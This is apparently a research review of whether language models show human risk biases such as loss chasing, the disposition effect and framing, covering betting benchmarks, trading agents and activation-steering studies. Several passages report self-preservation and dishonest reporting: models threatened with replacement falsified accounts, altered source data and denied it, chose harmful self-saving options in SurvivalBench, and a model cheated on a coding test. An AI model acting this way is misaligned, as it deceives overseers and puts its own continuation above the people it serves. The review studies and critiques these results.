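By this standard, GPT-5.4's response looks doubtful. It kept entering hands but raised less, so it must have called more often, which a short-stacked player should usually avoid. The other models entered fewer hands, which fits the advice better. But Rong and colleagues' measures count a raise to 25 the same as an all-in bet, so they cannot show how closely any model followed the advice. In one published hand, MiMo-V2.5-Pro raised to 25 with a queen and an eight, called a further raise and later folded, after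 putting 40 of its 100 chips into the pot.

The results also omit the average number of chips that short-stacked players gained or lost, which would be the most direct test. The prompt instructed the models to consider their position, the pot odds and the stack sizes, but didn't specify whether to maximise their average winnings or avoid running out of chips.

### Few chips without a recent loss

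The published hands indicate that stacks returned to their starting sizes after each hand, so a model with 100 chips in this experiment had not lost 900 in earlier hands. In one session, a player lost 80 chips in the first hand and began the second with 1,000 again. The prompt also described only the current hand, whereas Lee and colleagues' slot-machine prompts listed past results.

The poker study therefore tests how models respond to having few chips, but not how they respond to having just lost many. A player that still measured its losses from the original 1,000 chips might take more risk to get back to even. Researchers could test this by letting one player fall from 1,000 chips to 100 during a session, keeping those hands in the conversation, and comparing its play with a player that started with 100.

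The distinction also affects how to interpret caution. If stacks reset after each hand, a model with 100 chips risks less per hand than a model with 1,000, because it can lose at most 100, and it can play the next hand whatever happens. Rong and colleagues interpret the caution as sensitivity to being less able to absorb losses, but a learned rule about playing short stacks would produce much the same behaviour.

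### A season of football bets

Agents in KellyBench incur losses from their own bets. Grady and colleagues had five models bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, which had matches on 120 days. On each of those days, the agent saw the bookmakers' odds and could bet on the result of each match or on whether it would have more than 2.5 goals. It also had decades of match data and could write programs to forecast results. After each day, it received the results and its new balance.

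The reward for each day was the logarithm of the ratio of the new balance to the old one. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final balance to the starting balance, so the Kelly rule applies, and falling behind is no reason to stake a larger share of the balance. Losing everything is the worst possible result. The agent had to bet at least once a day, but it could bet as little as a penny.

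The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3 percent. An agent whose forecasts were no better than the market's would lose about 5 percent of each stake on average, and should therefore have bet as little as possible. Each model played the season five times:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
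| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and a profit over one season may be luck. When Grady and colleagues simulated many seasons by resampling Claude Opus 4.6's daily results, about a third ended in profit even though the model lost money on average. A person with two years' experience building football models earned 5.1 percent from 39 bets, but their own forecasts implied a 38 percent chance of losing money.

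### Why the agents lost

The models lost mainly because they misjudged probabilities. On the bets they placed, all five models' estimates were less accurate than the probabilities implied by the bookmakers' odds. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which lost the least, and largest for Kimi K2.5, which lost the most.

One of Claude's runs shows that a badly wrong forecast can produce a large bet, even with a cautious staking rule and no loss to chase. Claude's forecasting program gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1 percent chance of beating the champions, Manchester City. The bookmaker was offering eight times the stake, which implies a 12.5 percent chance. The Kelly stake is 32 percent of the balance using the program's estimate and zero using the bookmaker's. Claude bet £17 of its £220, about a quarter of the larger Kelly stake, plus £11 on two other outcomes of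 the same match, and lost all £28.

Other agents had a sound plan but did not carry it out. In 7 of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it when betting. One Kimi run staked £251, 98 percent of its balance, on a single match because of a malformed command. The bet was not a desperate one, since the agent had started with £220 and was ahead at the time.

Failing to adapt made losses worse. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three reviews of its own results and correctly identified that it assumed a fixed rate of draws and overestimated home advantage, but it corrected neither fault. Runs in which the agent fully adapted its approach lost 11.1 percent on average, compared with 49.6 percent for partly adaptive runs and 70.0 percent for those that did not adapt. Some of this difference may reflect which models adapted, since GPT-5.4 was both the most adaptive and the most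 successful. Adapting was not always essential, as Claude's most profitable run used the same system all season and benefited from small stakes.

A few runs come closer to loss chasing:

- **GLM-5:** One run reached £464 after winning several long-shot bets, then kept backing outsiders over the last fifteen days of matches and finished at £155. It may have been trying to recover its losses, or just repeating what had worked.
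- **Gemini 3.1 Pro:** One run deliberately relaxed its rule for choosing bets until it accepted an expected loss of 10 percent, and went bankrupt.
- **Kimi K2.5:** One run ignored its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its final bet. With a logarithmic reward, this is a mistake unless the bet is certain to win.

Grady and colleagues do not compare the agents' stakes after wins and after losses, so none of these cases is conclusive.

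Several agents reduced their bets instead of chasing their losses. After a series of losses, one Claude run cut its stakes from 25 to 15 percent of the Kelly amount. A GPT-5.4 run found that its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market's and bet a penny at a time on 60 percent of the match days. Another GPT-5.4 run seems to have kept staking 8 percent of its balance through ten losing bets in a row. Its next reported stake was £8.64, which implies a balance of about £108, down from a peak of £496. That bet won at ten times the stake, and the run finished with the highest return of all 25.

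Claude Opus 4.6 also lost less when it had access to the criteria that experts used to score the agents' strategies, with an average loss of 0.7 percent over three further runs. The odds and the season were the same, so much of the original loss came from how the agents approached the task. These results cover a single season and models available in early 2026.

### Company losses and the threat of dismissal

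In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models play an agent that prepared a company's annual accounts. In the prompt, they warned the agent that the board would replace it if the company made losses in consecutive years. They also said that the board would compare the report with the source data, but that nobody would monitor changes to the data itself.

The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each completed the five years five times, so there were 20 reports for each year:

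| Year | Company result | Reports with a false profit | Runs in which the agent altered the source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | Loss | 7 | 7 |
| 2023 | Loss | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | Loss | 14 | 9 |

When questioned afterwards, every model except GLM-4.5 denied having changed the data.

The profitable years are the control condition. The prompt already included the threat in those years, yet all 40 reports were accurate, so the models could do the accounts and the threat alone did not lead them to falsify anything. But they had no reason to invent a profit when the company had made one. The experiment did not test losses without the threat, so it cannot show how much of the falsification the threat caused. A model might also have falsified the accounts because it expected the board to prefer good news, or because the note about monitoring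 suggested that it should.

Some of the models' written reasoning mentioned keeping the job, which is evidence that the threat was one cause. The rise in false reports is also consistent with this, because the danger of dismissal grew with each consecutive loss. GLM-4.5 reported the first loss honestly in all five runs, then falsified the second in two runs and the third in four. However, all five years were part of one conversation, so a model that had already reported a false profit may have continued the pattern.

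Lu and colleagues also warned the models that they would be dismissed for unfair reporting. GLM-4.5 then stopped falsifying the accounts, but Gemini still did so in all five runs, DeepSeek in four and Qwen in one.

These results don't measure willingness to gamble. An agent can take a bad gamble while obeying every rule, but falsifying accounts is wrong whatever the chance of being caught. In this scenario, falsifying them even looked like the safer option for the agent, because the prompt suggested that nobody would notice, while an honest report put its position at risk. A very cautious agent might therefore be more likely to falsify the accounts than a reckless one.

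A threatened agent that put the company's remaining money into a long shot would be closer to gambling for resurrection. Researchers could test for this by offering the agent a safe investment and a risky one, both permitted, and comparing its choices with and without the threat.

### A thousand threatened agents

Lu and colleagues then built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system faces shutdown or replacement. The threat can come from a better competitor, poor performance, public criticism, an ethics board or the operator's bankruptcy. The model can either follow law and ethics, which may end its operation, or save itself by harming others, for example by hiding a fault or falsifying a record. Lu and colleagues call the harmful option "risky", but the risk is mainly to other people.

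Each model gave two answers, one for users and one that supposedly nobody would see. GPT-5 Chat chose the harmful option 92.7 percent of the time in its hidden answers and 0.9 percent of the time in its public ones. The hidden rate was 68.2 percent for Grok 4 and only 2.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, which also refused to answer about a third of the questions.

Asking for a public answer and a secret one may encourage a model to write a story in which the two differ. The scenarios also stressed that the harmful action would be hard to detect. When Lu and colleagues asked three small models for a single choice instead, they chose the harmful option much less often:

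| Model | Public answer | Hidden answer | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 45.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.1% | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 14.1% | 14.0% | 6.3% |

The high rates for larger models may therefore depend heavily on the format, although Lu and colleagues did not report single-answer results for them. The single-answer rate also rose when the prompt added that fulfilling the mission mattered most and that a shut-down system was useless. It went from 8.2 to 46.4 percent for Qwen3 8B and roughly doubled for the other two models.

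## Selling winners and holding losers in trading

Investors tend to sell assets that have gained value sooner than assets that have lost value, a pattern called the disposition effect. In an experimental market, language models were slightly more likely to sell when their shares were in profit, but this may be because the shares were then priced above their known value. Four trading agents with preset exit rules closed losing trades sooner than winning ones, a pattern such rules tend to produce.

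### Measuring the effect

Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman identified the effect in 1985, as *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026) recounts. Counting sales is not enough to detect it, because in a rising market most holdings are in profit and most sales will be too. Terrance Odean's 1998 measure therefore compares what investors sold with what they could have sold. An investor realizes a gain or loss by selling, while a paper gain or loss belongs to an asset the investor still holds. On each day with a sale, researchers count all four. *Does social media information affect individual investor disposition effect?* (2026) gives the formulas:

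PGR = realized gains / (realized gains + paper gains)

PLR = realized losses / (realized losses + paper losses)

Disposition effect = PGR − PLR

PGR is the proportion of gains realized and PLR the proportion of losses realized. Here are two investors who each begin the day with ten stocks:

| | Investor A | Investor B |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks in profit | 5, of which 3 sold | 8, of which 4 sold |
| Stocks at a loss | 5, of which 1 sold | 2, of which 1 sold |
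| PGR | 60% | 50% |
| PLR | 20% | 50% |
| Disposition effect | 40 points | 0 |

Investor B sold four winners and only one loser but shows no disposition effect, because half of each group went.

Some researchers divide PGR by PLR instead, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) reports that Odean's ratio for 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker was about 1.5.

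### Why investors do it

Prospect theory can predict the effect if investors measure gains and losses from the purchase price. Suppose someone bought a share at 100, and its price will next rise or fall by 20 with equal probability. We again use the 1992 value function without probability weighting.

| Price now | Value of selling | Value of holding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 14.0 | 12.8 | Sell |
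| 80 | −31.4 | −28.9 | Hold |

The outlook for the share is the same in both rows. But the theory does not always predict the effect. If the next move were 40 instead of 20, holding the losing share would lead to a gain of 20 or a loss of 60. That gamble is worth −34.3, so the investor would sell the loser too.

Investors can also measure gains and losses from a reference point other than the purchase price. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investor who buys at $300 and sees the price rise to $400, then fall to $350. This is a gain of $50 from the purchase price or a loss of $50 from the peak.

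Another explanation is reluctance to admit an error. Selling at a loss makes the mistake final, while selling at a profit confirms that the purchase was good. This resembles the self-justification account of sunk costs, and the reluctance should be weaker if someone else chose the asset.

Investors may also believe that prices will return to earlier levels. This is the only one of the three explanations that can make the behaviour rational, because it concerns the asset's future price. If there is good evidence that price changes tend to reverse, an investor should keep shares that have fallen and sell those that have risen. The purchase price is still a sunk cost, and matters only if it affects the tax due on a sale.

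### One-off decisions

Hashimoto and colleagues told three models that they had bought ten shares at 300, then gave them a new price and asked for one order. When the price was above 300 and at a record high, GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 trials. When it was below 300 and at a record low, GPT-4o bought more shares in 90 of 100. Qwen 2.5 7B behaved similarly, selling in 86 trials at the high and buying in 93 at the low.

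These choices look like a strong disposition effect, but a model that expected the price to return to 300 would have made them too, and nobody asked the models for a forecast. The prompt discouraged orders of zero, which pushed models to buy or sell even if they would otherwise have done nothing. It also asked them to explain their emotions, which may have encouraged them to act like typical investors.

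Yee and Koh reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report a disposition ratio of 0.06 for models playing a rational investor and at most 0.21 for models playing a biased one, compared with 1.60 for people. They call 0.06 a near-zero effect and suggest that models lack people's emotional attachment to what they own.

If the 0.06 is the proportion of gains realized divided by the proportion of losses realized, as in the human benchmark, the models realized losses about 17 times as readily as gains, which would be a strong disposition effect in reverse. If it is a difference between the two proportions, it cannot be compared with the human ratio of 1.60. The baseline also came from models told to act as analytical investors, so it is weak evidence of how they trade without that instruction.

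### A market where everyone knows the value

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had models trade with each other over 20 periods. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5 percent interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.7. After the last period, the experimenters bought back every share for 14.

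A share was therefore always worth 14 to someone who cared only about average payoffs. One period before the end, it would bring in 0.7 + 14 = 14.7 on average, the same as 14 in cash with interest. This calculation also applies to every earlier period. The agents' prompt included this value and instructions to be rational and maximise their final wealth.

Fourteen models took part, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Some markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 copies each of two models. In every period, the agents updated written plans, forecast the price up to ten periods ahead and submitted orders. They earned a bonus for accurate forecasts. They could not borrow, and they could sell only shares they owned.

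Ouyang and Sui then tested whether an agent was more likely to be a net seller when its shares were in profit. In simplified form, their regression was:

net seller = β × in profit + γ × average price forecast + adjustments

An agent was a net seller if it offered to sell more shares than it offered to buy. It was in profit if the last price was above the average price it had paid. The table gives β in percentage points, first without the forecast term and then with it:

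| Adjustments | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's usual tendency to sell | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| The same, plus differences between periods and between markets | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The first column covers 65,303 observations and the second 60,850. All four estimates are statistically significant.

The forecast term tests the belief explanation, which is that agents sold in profit only because they expected the price to fall. If that were true, β should drop to about zero once the regression accounts for their forecasts. It stayed positive, although it fell by two thirds in the simpler version, so the agents' stated forecasts do not explain the whole pattern. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the purchase price has its own influence on selling.

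A positive β could also come from agents that ignored their purchase price and sold when the price was above the known value of 14. Ouyang and Sui treated each agent as if it had paid 14 for each of its four initial shares, so an agent that had bought no more was in profit exactly when the price was above 14. At a price of 18, such an agent has a good reason to sell a share worth 14, whatever it paid, and this may be true even if it forecasts a price of 19 in the next period.

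A stronger test would compare agents that had paid different prices but were trading in the same market and period, because they would all face the same market price, value and history. The adjustments in the table do not do this, because they control for market and period separately, while the price in each market changed from period to period.

The estimate is also more informative about some models than others. When all the agents were copies of DeepSeek V3, the price stayed almost exactly at 14, so hardly any of them ever had a gain or loss. With GPT-4o mini, the price typically differed from 14 by about 10. Ouyang and Sui say that the effect persisted across all the models, but the published coefficients pool the models together.

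Finally, this measure differs from Odean's. Agents traded only one asset, so they could not choose between selling a winner and selling a loser, and the regression counts orders whether or not they led to a sale.

### Keeping a trading style after losses

Traders can also persist with a losing strategy. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) simulated trading in five American stocks using 2024 prices. Each of the 32 agents traded on either price trends or company accounts, and decided every ten trading days whether to switch to the other strategy. Half had a loss-averse persona.

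The loss aversion score used only the ten-day blocks after which an agent kept its style. If the agent's return had dropped since the previous block, the size of the drop counted towards the score. Otherwise the block counted as zero. The loss-averse agents scored higher with all four models tested. In a random pair with one agent from each group, the loss-averse agent has the higher score 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o mini and 76 to 79 percent for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen.

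This largely tests whether the models follow instructions, because both personas included instructions about the behaviour that the score was meant to detect. The loss-averse persona included holding or adding to losing positions and postponing major switches after losses, while the other included cutting losses and ignoring sunk costs. A persona about following the crowd, which did not mention switching styles, had a significant effect in only one of the four models.

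Li and colleagues also ran GPT-4o mini without personas and found no difference between two randomly chosen groups. We would expect this whether or not the model tends to persist after losses, since both groups consisted of the same kind of agent. To find a default tendency, researchers would need to compare how often agents without personas switch after a loss and after a gain. Another weakness of the score is that it counts a drop in return from 5 to 3 percent the same way as a real loss.

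### Agents with exit rules

The trading company Hygentra has published a record of four of its agents, which mostly traded cryptocurrency contracts between February and August 2026. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, analysed their 2,627 closed trades:

| Agent's strategy | Trades | Typical time held, winners | Typical time held, losers | Average return per trade |
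|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 178 | 69 hours | 51 hours | +0.836% |
| Trend following | 593 | 5.2 hours | 4.8 hours | +0.062% |
| Breakout | 349 | 5.2 hours | 3.6 hours | +0.028% |
| Momentum | 1,507 | 4.6 hours | 2.2 hours | −0.043% |

All four held winning trades longer than losing ones, the opposite of what the disposition effect predicts. But when the model opened a trade, it set a stop, the price at which to give up, and a target, the price at which to take the profit. Separate software then closed the trade at one of those prices, so the model did not have to decide to accept each loss.

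The stops were closer than the targets, and this alone makes losing trades shorter. If a price moves at random, with a stop at distance a and a target at distance b, trades that reach the target last longer on average than trades that reach the stop by a factor of

b(b + 2a) / (a(a + 2b))

The momentum and breakout agents typically set targets 2.5 times as far away as their stops, which gives a factor of about 1.9. The other two agents typically set targets twice as far away, which gives a factor of 1.6. These figures are only a rough guide, because the actual trades also had partial exits and stops that moved with the price. But they show that an agent can close losers sooner without making any decision after the trade opens.

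The model could still have shown a disposition effect by setting distant stops and close targets. It did not set them that way, but it chose both within a framework people had written into its prompt. Naja and colleagues also found that the agents did not set wider stops after losses. This is weak evidence against loss chasing, because a stop's distance does not measure how much money was at stake.

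The sample is also limited to four agents, and the momentum agent made 57 percent of the trades. About 82 percent of all trades were simulated, and a configuration change switched off the stops and targets for part of August. Holding times for closed trades also leave out positions the agents could have sold but kept, which Odean's measure includes. Closing losers quickly did not guarantee a profit, since the momentum agent had the largest proportional gap in holding times and was the only one to lose money on average.

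### Agents that choose when to sell

Live trading by agents with more control over their exits gives mixed evidence. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied two groups of agents run by their own laboratory. In the first group, users created the agents, which mostly traded with simulated money at live prices. Of 6,400 closed positions, 43.2 percent were up by at least 3 percent at some point within 24 hours of opening, but 49.3 percent of those closed at a loss.

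This does not look like a habit of selling winners too early. It is also not clearly a mistake, because nobody knows at the time that a price has peaked. In a later sample, half of the positions lasted about two hours or less, so if the 24-hour window continued after a sale, some of the missed gains may have come after the agent had sold.

Other results from this group are mixed on whether the agents held losers too long. Replacing the agents' exits with a fixed stop at 2 percent and a target at 4 percent would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position. Most of the improvement came from avoiding very large losses, so the agents had let some losing positions run too far. But they also traded with borrowed money and often bet too much on volatile assets, which would also cause large losses. Positions held for more than a day, however, had a median return of +0.23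 percent, against −0.15 percent for those held for less than an hour. If the agents had mainly held on to losers, we would expect the longest-held positions to do worse.

In the other group, 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. Of 908 launch-day buyers, 82 still held their tokens when Barton and colleagues checked, and 89 percent of those holders were at a loss. The agents may have sold winners and kept losers, but a fall in the price would probably also have left anyone still holding at a loss.

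Barton and colleagues do not report the proportions of gains and losses realized (PGR and PLR) for either group. Public contests that publish only results do not provide these figures either. In Alpha Arena, six models each traded $10,000 of real money, but a model's profit or loss does not show which positions it sold and which it kept.

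## Recalled experiment or working disposition?

Language models learn from text that describes the classic experiments and their results, so a model that answers like a person may be reproducing behavior described in that text. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found a human-like framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. Bose never found a sunk cost effect. Other researchers have found that a model's internal activity can contain information about a loss or a risk without that information reliably affecting its bets.

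### Three explanations of a human-like answer

Suppose a model picks the sure programme in the disease problem when the prompt counts lives saved, and the gamble when it counts deaths. It may have a standing tendency to treat gains and losses this way. It may recognise a famous experiment and supply the answer that participants usually give. Or it may follow a cue in the prompt, such as a role that calls for taking risks. These explanations make different predictions about new content and about tasks that carry no label:

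| Explanation | Famous problem, not named | New problem, not named | New problem, named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing tendency | Effect | Effect | Effect of similar size |
| Recognised experiment | Effect if the model recognises it | Little or no effect | Effect if the model knows what such experiments find |
| Cue in the prompt | Effect only with the cue | Effect only with the cue | Effect if the name works as a cue |

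The last two explanations overlap when the prompt names the experiment, because the name both identifies it and hints at the expected behaviour. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

### Naming the experiment

Bose varied the label, the content and the persona separately. The prompt either named the experiment or presented the problem as a routine task. The content was either the textbook disease outbreak or an invented logistics failure with the same structure. The model had either no persona or one of two single-sentence personas. One was warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, and the other was skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others.

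The table shows the framing effect, which is the percentage of sure choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. Each percentage comes from about 160 answers. The effect in people is about 50 percentage points.

| Content | Experiment named | No persona | Agreeable persona | Skeptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | No | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Invented | No | 2 | 4 | −14 |
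| Textbook | Yes | 62 | 56 | −32 |
| Invented | Yes | 79 | 54 | −46 |

Without a name or persona in the prompt, the model took the sure option almost every time under both wordings. A standing tendency to be swayed by the wording should have shown up here if it were as strong as it is in people, but a weaker one could have gone unnoticed because rates so close to 100 percent leave little room for a difference.

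When the experiment was named, the model took the sure option in the textbook problem 99 percent of the time under gain wording and 38 percent under loss wording. The framing effect was larger in the invented problem, though it should have been largest in the textbook problem if the model had simply recalled the published result. The model may instead know in general terms what a framing experiment is supposed to show, and choose accordingly. It may also behave differently whenever it knows it is in an experiment.

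Calling the framing problem a study of some other bias in the prompt would help to separate these possibilities, but Bose has not yet tried this. The framing effect should remain if any mention of an experiment is enough to produce it, and disappear if the model acts out whichever effect the prompt names. The comparison between textbook and invented content also needs more scenarios, because Bose used only one of each.

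The skeptical persona reversed the effect, which is hard to explain if the effect is a standing tendency. A model that has learned the expected answer and is told to be comfortable disagreeing might give the opposite one. But the same persona also changed the model's choices when the prompt did not name the experiment, and the model chose the sure option about half the time instead of nearly always. In another of Bose's experiments, the persona almost entirely determined whether the model agreed to a burdensome favour. The agreeable persona always agreed and the skeptical one almost never did, whether or not the person asking had done it a favour first.

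The sunk cost effect was exactly zero in nine of the twelve conditions and no more than 2 points in the other three. Naming the experiment made no difference, so mentioning a famous bias in a prompt does not always produce it. The prompt's statement that abandoning was more cost-effective may have outweighed the experiment's name.

### The same result with different causes

Bose's framing and sunk cost results come from gpt-oss-120B alone, and other models may differ. Chandramouli and Gernand, for example, found human-like framing effects in all six models they tested.

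Bose did test three models for conformity, and the results show how much the explanation can vary between models. In Solomon Asch's experiment, several people working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. Participants go along with the group a little over a third of the time. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but it conformed 83 percent of the time when the prompt did, often after stating the correct answer. The other two models, both Llama models, hardly ever conformed in either case.

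Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46 percent of the time in the textbook task when the agreeable persona was added to the named version. When Bose replaced the lines with invented symbols, the figure fell to 4 percent, as we would expect if the model was recalling a specific experiment. For gpt-oss-120B, it fell only from 97 to 86 percent. Both models gave human-like answers in the textbook task, but probably for different reasons.

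A human-like answer can also be a sensible use of the information in the prompt. In anchoring experiments, people's estimates move towards an arbitrary number they have just seen. When gpt-oss-120B could answer a question from its training, the number did not affect its answer. When the question concerned an invented quantity, its estimate was almost the same as the number, whether or not Bose had named the experiment. The number was the only information available, so relying on it is not clearly a bias.

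Payne offers a different argument against recall. A model that had memorised "gamble more when facing losses" should follow that rule on every topic, yet in Payne's scenarios the effect was strong in sport and reversed in career decisions. This counts against a simple memorised rule. But the facts also changed between the gain and loss versions, so a model could have memorised the rule and still depart from it for good reasons.

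### Reading and changing internal activity

Changing the prompt can show when a behaviour appears, but gives only indirect evidence of what produces it. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record the activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text. To look for a variable such as whether a loss is settled, they average the activations over two sets of prompts and subtract:

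v = average activations for settled losses − average activations for open losses

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can read the variable from a new prompt by measuring how far its activations lie along v. They can also add the direction while the model is producing its answer, which is known as steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength of the push, with a negative α pushing the other way.

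A successful reading shows only that the activations contain the information. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated several published readings with much simpler data. It gave each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it, then averaged these lists over a text, ignoring word order. In stories written to avoid naming the character's emotion, the averages were enough to rank a story with a given emotion above a story with a different one 84 to 88 percent of the time. A reading of "desperation" or "loss" may therefore reflect little more than the prompt's vocabulary.

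Steering is a stronger test because researchers change the model's internal activity and measure the effect on its choice. A large change in any direction can disrupt the model, so they use random changes of the same size as a control. They also check whether steering in the opposite direction has the opposite effect.

### Open and settled losses

Alex Imas found that people took more risk after a loss on paper, but less after a loss settled by a transfer of money. This realization effect helps reconcile the conflicting evidence on what people do after losing. Until a loss is settled, people consider the next bet together with it, so a chance to break even is especially attractive. Once the loss is settled, they consider the next bet separately, and their reference point moves to their present balance. In the earlier example of a person who had lost 100, the same change of reference point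 turned a decision to bet into a decision to stop.

Later work found the effect in casino records and extended it to gains, although the effect seems to occur only in gambles with a small chance of a large win.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested 25 models on short scenarios with open or settled gains and losses. Each model chose its next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a level of slot-machine risk from 1 to 5. The models responded to the earlier outcomes, but not as people do. They wagered more after larger settled losses than after a small one, whereas people become more cautious after settled losses. Small open losses lowered wagers and large ones raised them.

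The analysis compared open losses with an open account at break-even, and settled losses with a small settled loss. A more direct test would compare the same loss in its open and settled forms. Pooling 25 models could also hide a realization effect in some of them.

Walsh and Barkett then examined the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They used 756 pairs of prompts, which differed in whether the outcome was open or settled, to find a direction in those activations. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91 percent of a separate set of 756 pairs, and in 81 percent of 324 pairs that also asked for a bet or an investment. The activations distinguished open from settled outcomes fairly well.

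This difference did not explain the bets. Prompts that scored one standard deviation higher drew wagers about 84 francs larger, but after Walsh and Barkett accounted for other differences between the prompts, such as the topic and the amount, the gap shrank to about 5 francs, which could be due to chance. Within matched pairs, a bigger difference in score did not predict a bigger difference in wager.

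Steering also had no reliable effect:

| Push | Average change in wager (francs) | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| −50 (towards open) | +11.8 | 0 |
| +50 (towards settled) | +7.2 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.2 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.2 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.8 | 0 |

Pushes in both directions raised the average wager slightly, so the small changes probably have nothing to do with whether the loss was settled.

However, the push may have been a poor way to change how the model interpreted the situation. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled or still on paper. Pushing towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14 to 20 percent, and accuracy stayed close to chance throughout. Some of these prompts repeated the instructions by mistake, so the check is rough. But if a push barely changes the model's answer about the loss, its failure to change the bets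 is weak evidence that the bets don't depend on the loss. Walsh and Barkett pushed at a single layer and at the last position in the text, and a broader push might work better.

### Directions that do move bets

Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting a model's bets and steering them in Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 3.1 8B, the two open models from their slot-machine experiments. They could weakly predict the share of its balance that a model was about to stake from its activations just before the bet. After controlling for the balance and round number, the prediction explained about 17 percent of the remaining variation for Gemma and 11 percent for LLaMA. Pushing the activations along the direction used for this prediction changed the bets no more than a random push did.

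They then built another direction from the models' own betting. For each round, they calculated how much larger the staked share was than usual at the same balance and stage of the game, which removes the automatic rise in the share as the balance falls. The direction is the average activation in the boldest quarter of rounds minus the average in the most cautious quarter.

Adding this direction raised the share staked in both models more than random pushes of the same size did. Stronger pushes had larger effects. Removing the direction lowered the average share by 3.7 percentage points for Gemma and 5.2 points for LLaMA.

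An earlier attempt to push a single layer had not changed the bets, so Lee and colleagues tried groups of six neighbouring layers and kept the group with the largest effect. Walsh and Barkett's null result also comes from a single layer, which is another reason to treat it with caution. The choice of layers may also have put the first direction at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues had derived it from a later layer than the ones they pushed.

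The successful direction affects bold betting in general and does not isolate loss chasing, because the boldest rounds could have followed wins or losses. Building a direction for loss chasing would require comparing activations after a win and after a loss at the same balance, then testing whether the difference changes the next bet.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found a similar contrast in four open models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B. The models turned over cards in one game and pumped up a balloon in another. In both games, each further step could bring a larger reward but risked a loss.

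| Source of the direction | Changed risk taking | Changed answers to questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking personality | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |

Pushing a model to describe itself as a risk-taker did not make it take more risk. By combining two directions, Kocielnik and colleagues even made a model report more caution while taking more risk. Similarly, Marks and Vollberg found that models' ratings of gains and losses poorly predicted their gambles.

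A direction built from bets might only make the model produce larger numbers. To check this, Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of each direction that matched cues such as large quantities and the wording of the task. The directions built from choices kept 74 percent of their effect on behaviour, compared with 32 percent for those built from instructions. But the directions built from choices kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other game, so they do not seem to represent a general attitude to risk. Lee and colleagues found more carry-over in Gemma, where seven of ten predictions about other gambling tasks held, but they had set the pass mark at eight in advance.

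*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) also used directions based on a model's measured choices, and these directions could make Gemma 2 9B either more or less willing to gamble. In all three studies, such directions changed how much risk the model took.

### What repeated failure changes

The experiments that found no sunk cost effect mostly gave the model a short summary and asked for one answer. A long task adds repeated failures, and several studies have found that these change a model's internal activity.

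In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built directions for 171 emotions from stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary of this work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a coding task with an impossibly tight time limit. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose after each failed attempt and fell once a cheating solution passed the tests. Across similar tasks, the model cheated more often when pushed towards "desperate" and less often when pushed towards "calm".

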